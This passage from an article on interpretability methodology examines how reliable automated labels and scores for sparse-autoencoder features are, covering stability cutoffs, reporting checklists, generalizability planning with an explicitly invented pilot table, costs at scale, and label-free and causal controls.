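- The overlap between the lists of top features is at least twice what chance would produce.

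The default is to vary the draws, because they are the easiest to repeat and often the least stable condition. If scores fail either requirement, van der Ben and colleagues advise using them cautiously, or not at all, to compare papers, unless the papers standardize their methods. They describe meeting both requirements as a minimum condition that doesn't establish validity.

Both cutoffs are arbitrary, but we can work out what they allow. The ICC cutoff comes from a guideline in a chiropractic journal, and van der Ben and colleagues accept that lower values can be good enough for some purposes. If scores are roughly normally distributed, about 32% of the features in the top tenth will be there again on the next run at an ICC of 0.5, compared with 51% at 0.75 and 69% at 0.9. An ICC of 0.5 is therefore too low for publishing a list of the best features.

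The overlap cutoff is weaker still. In a pool of 239 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so lists can pass with an average overlap of less than one feature. Detection scores on Pythia passed this part of the check across draws, with 2.1 times the chance overlap, although only about one feature in ten reappeared. The requirement also gets easier to meet as the pool grows. With 16,384 features, sharing one of ten is about 170 times the chance level. Reporting the number of shared features next to the number expected by chance is more informative than reporting the ratio.

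### The Minimum Reporting Checklist

The same study proposes a list of details for every paper that uses automated scores:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
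| Stability | An ICC, the overlap of top features, or both |

The checklist is short enough that researchers might actually use it, but it leaves out several things that affect scores.

A paper should report its activation threshold, which helps determine which features get a score. Van der Ben and colleagues counted a feature as active only if its activation exceeded 0.1 somewhere in the corpus for Pythia, or 100 for Apertus, whose activations are much larger. On the Pile, 258 Pythia features had at least one activating text, but only 143 had at least ten. A paper should also report how many features it excluded, especially when comparing methods, since an autoencoder with many rarely active features may have more features left out.

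The checklist omits the scorer too. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed and list this among their study's limitations. The checklist also has no field for human raters, though their number, instructions and agreement before discussion all matter.

The Stability Check has gaps too. It doesn't require an interval, so an estimate can pass by chance. For simulation on Pythia, the ICC across explainers was 0.57, above the cutoff, but its 95% interval ran from 0.36 to 0.73. The check also changes only one condition at a time, so it can miss how much scores change when several conditions differ at once, as they usually do between two papers.

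### A fuller template

A table of variance components can fill most of these gaps. The one below is for an imaginary pilot study of detection scores, and **all its numbers are invented**. The study covers 200 features, five datasets and four raters, each an explainer paired with a scorer. Every combination of feature, dataset and rater has two independent draws of texts. Variances are in ten-thousandths, so the 40 for features corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.063 in the score.

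| Source | Levels | Fixed or random | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 200 | Random | 40 | 31–49 |
| Activation threshold | 1 (top 1%) | Fixed | Not estimated | – |
| Dataset | 5 | Random | 6 | 2–50 |
| Rater | 4 | Random | 10 | 3–139 |
| Feature × dataset | 200 × 5 | Random | 20 | 18–22 |
| Feature × rater | 200 × 4 | Random | 8 | 7–9 |
| Dataset × rater | 5 × 4 | Random | 1 | 0.5–3 |
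| Feature × dataset × rater | 200 × 5 × 4 | Random | 6 | 5–7 |
| Draw and residual | 2 per combination | Random | 24 | 23–25 |

The caption should list the datasets and the rater models, with model versions, and identify the kinds of text and rater they are meant to represent. The narrow intervals for the interactions apply only to datasets and raters of those kinds. The table uses a fixed threshold, so it supports no claims about other thresholds, which need a separate threshold curve. If people rate some of the features, their ratings should go in a separate table, since people and language models are not interchangeable as raters.

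From this table a reader can calculate how reliable a single score is when different things change:

| What changes | Reliability for ranking |
|---|---|
| Texts only | 0.76 |
| Texts and rater | 0.61 |
| Texts and dataset | 0.49 |
| Texts, rater and dataset | 0.41 |

These imaginary scores would easily pass the ICC part of the Stability Check with its default condition, but they would be a poor guide to how the features would rank in another laboratory.

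The table also gives the error in the units of the score, so no cutoff is needed. The formula for separating two concepts, $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$, also works for two features. Anand calls the result the minimum detectable difference. With one score per feature, $\sigma^2_\delta$ is 0.0058, so two features can be separated only if their scores differ by at least 0.21.

The minimum detectable difference is particularly useful for comparing methods because, unlike reliability coefficients, it does not depend on the variance between methods, which is hard to estimate from a handful of them. In Anand's data, its interval was within about 7% of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself. Anand also found 17 published improvements on the benchmark MT-Bench, and all were smaller than the difference a single judge could detect.

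### Planning the number of datasets and raters

Suppose the researchers now want a generalizability coefficient $G$ of 0.8 for ranking features. With $m_d$ datasets, $m_r$ raters and one draw per combination, the pilot predicts an error variance of

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{20}{m_d} + \frac{8}{m_r} + \frac{6+24}{m_d m_r}$$

Since the variance between features is 40, the error has to be 10 or less. One dataset can never achieve this, and two would need infinitely many raters. With 12 scores per feature, the options are:

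| Datasets | Raters | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.797 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.803 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.77 |

Six datasets and two raters are just enough to reach the target, and they reduce the minimum detectable difference from 0.21 to 0.09. But the pilot's estimates are uncertain. If every relevant component were at the unfavorable end of its interval, $G$ would be only 0.74. Eight datasets and three raters would keep $G$ above 0.8 even then, but would require twice as many ratings.

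An acceptance cutoff is harder to plan for, because it also matters whether some raters are stricter overall than others. With six datasets and two raters, the dependability index $\Phi$ is 0.72, but the rater variance could be anywhere from 3 to 139, which alone would put $\Phi$ between 0.33 and 0.76. The practical solution is to name one explainer and scorer, treat them as fixed, and apply the cutoff only to scores from that pair.

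Anand's data on language-model judges give some reason to trust these formulas. When Anand averaged judges in groups of two or three, the variance due to their disagreements about particular systems shrank almost exactly as predicted (the median ratio of observed to predicted values was 1.01). Running the same judge repeatedly on the same question was never the best use of the available calls.

A better scoring template can also reduce the number of raters needed. On MT-Bench, reaching a $G$ of 0.8 took 18 judges with a generic rating scale, but only 3 with the benchmark's own template and reference answers.

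### The cost at millions of features

For methods that compare stored activations with a fixed list of concepts, repeating the labeling can add little computing time. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on a ConvNeXt network, computing the activations took 212 seconds, and 100 bootstrap resamples added 65 seconds, or about 30%. Memory use rose by about 15%. With 20,000 English words instead of about 1,200 concepts, the resampling took 349 seconds, longer than the 278 seconds for the activations. Yan and colleagues attribute this to CLIP-Dissect's similarity measure, which is slow with long lists.

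Labels written by language models take more compute to repeat, because every new set of examples needs another call to the explainer. But if researchers save the scorer's answer for each text, they can resample those answers to estimate the sampling error of one label's score without calling a model again.

A reliability study does not need to include every feature. A random sample of 250 features, with five draws per feature, estimates an ICC of 0.5 to within about 0.06. The imaginary pilot would take 16,000 calls, half for writing labels and half for scoring them. It would run for 16 hours at about 1,000 calls an hour, the speed of van der Ben and colleagues' draw experiment.

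A sample shows how reliable scores are in general, but it can't identify the best features in a pool of a million. At the prices Paulo and colleagues reported, writing a million labels and scoring each once by detection costs about $6,100. Twelve labels and scores per feature would cost about $73,000. A two-stage search, which scores every feature once and uses the twelve-score design only for the best candidates, is much cheaper.

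The first stage has to keep many features. If scores are normally distributed and have the imaginary pilot's reliability of 0.41, keeping the top 1,000 would retain only about 40% of the true top ten. Keeping the top 10,000 would retain about three quarters and cost about $730 more. Even then, "ten features that scored well in repeated tests" is a safer claim than "the ten most interpretable features".

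### Vague labels that never change

A standard that rewards stability could lead to vaguer labels. For one Pythia feature, van der Ben and colleagues' labels from five draws ranged from sections of academic papers to technical questions on forums. An explainer that wrote "formal or technical writing" every time would have looked more reliable, but its label would have been less informative. Ratings based only on top-activating examples would not penalize the vagueness either.

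The ICC offers some protection against vague labels, since it falls to zero if they all give their features the same score. A more direct test is to try each label on other units and see whether its score drops. In the example with six animal pictures, suppose a second unit is on for the three that don't show pets. "Animal" has an IoU of 0.5 for both units, so it doesn't distinguish them. "Pet" scores 1 for its own unit and 0 for the other. Researchers could report this drop alongside the reliability of the labels, using a measure that also passes the tests for missing and extra annotations.

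Chen recommends a similar control because simulation, like fuzzing, can give high scores to rules that ignore the label. On Neuronpedia's short snippets, where the strongest activation is usually in the middle, a rule that always picks the middle token had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true activations, while Jev, which read the labels, scored 0.48. The rule is perfectly repeatable, but its score doesn't measure the quality of any label. On passages cut at random positions, Jev scored 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with labels shuffled between features, and always picking the best fixed position scored 0.02. Chen suggests printing the results for the best label-free rule and for shuffled labels beside every score.

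### Whether causal tests matter more

Some researchers would rather spend the effort on causal tests, in which they change a unit and observe what the network does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a description of activations can't replace such tests, because a unit may contain information that the network doesn't use. A label, however stable, is therefore not enough to support a claim about what a unit does.

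But causal results also need interpretation. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their singing, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect doesn't show what the region alone does. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues conclude that one effect can fit several accounts of a component's role, and that researchers should derive predictions that distinguish between them.

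Causal measurements can also be unreliable. Hu and colleagues treat dependence on measurement choices as the starting point for every inference. Their examples include activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. The results can change with how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they use. Researchers could therefore report causal claims with the same template, using prompts, intervention strengths and outcome measures as facets.

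The intended use of a feature should determine what to test first. Someone who wants to steer a model with a feature should first test its effect, because a reliable label is of little help if turning the feature up does nothing. Someone who uses a feature only to detect legal text needs the label to hold for new documents, whether or not the model relies on the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that causal methods don't yet scale as far as automated descriptions, so researchers with a catalog of millions of features will often have to use descriptions to choose which ones to test causally.
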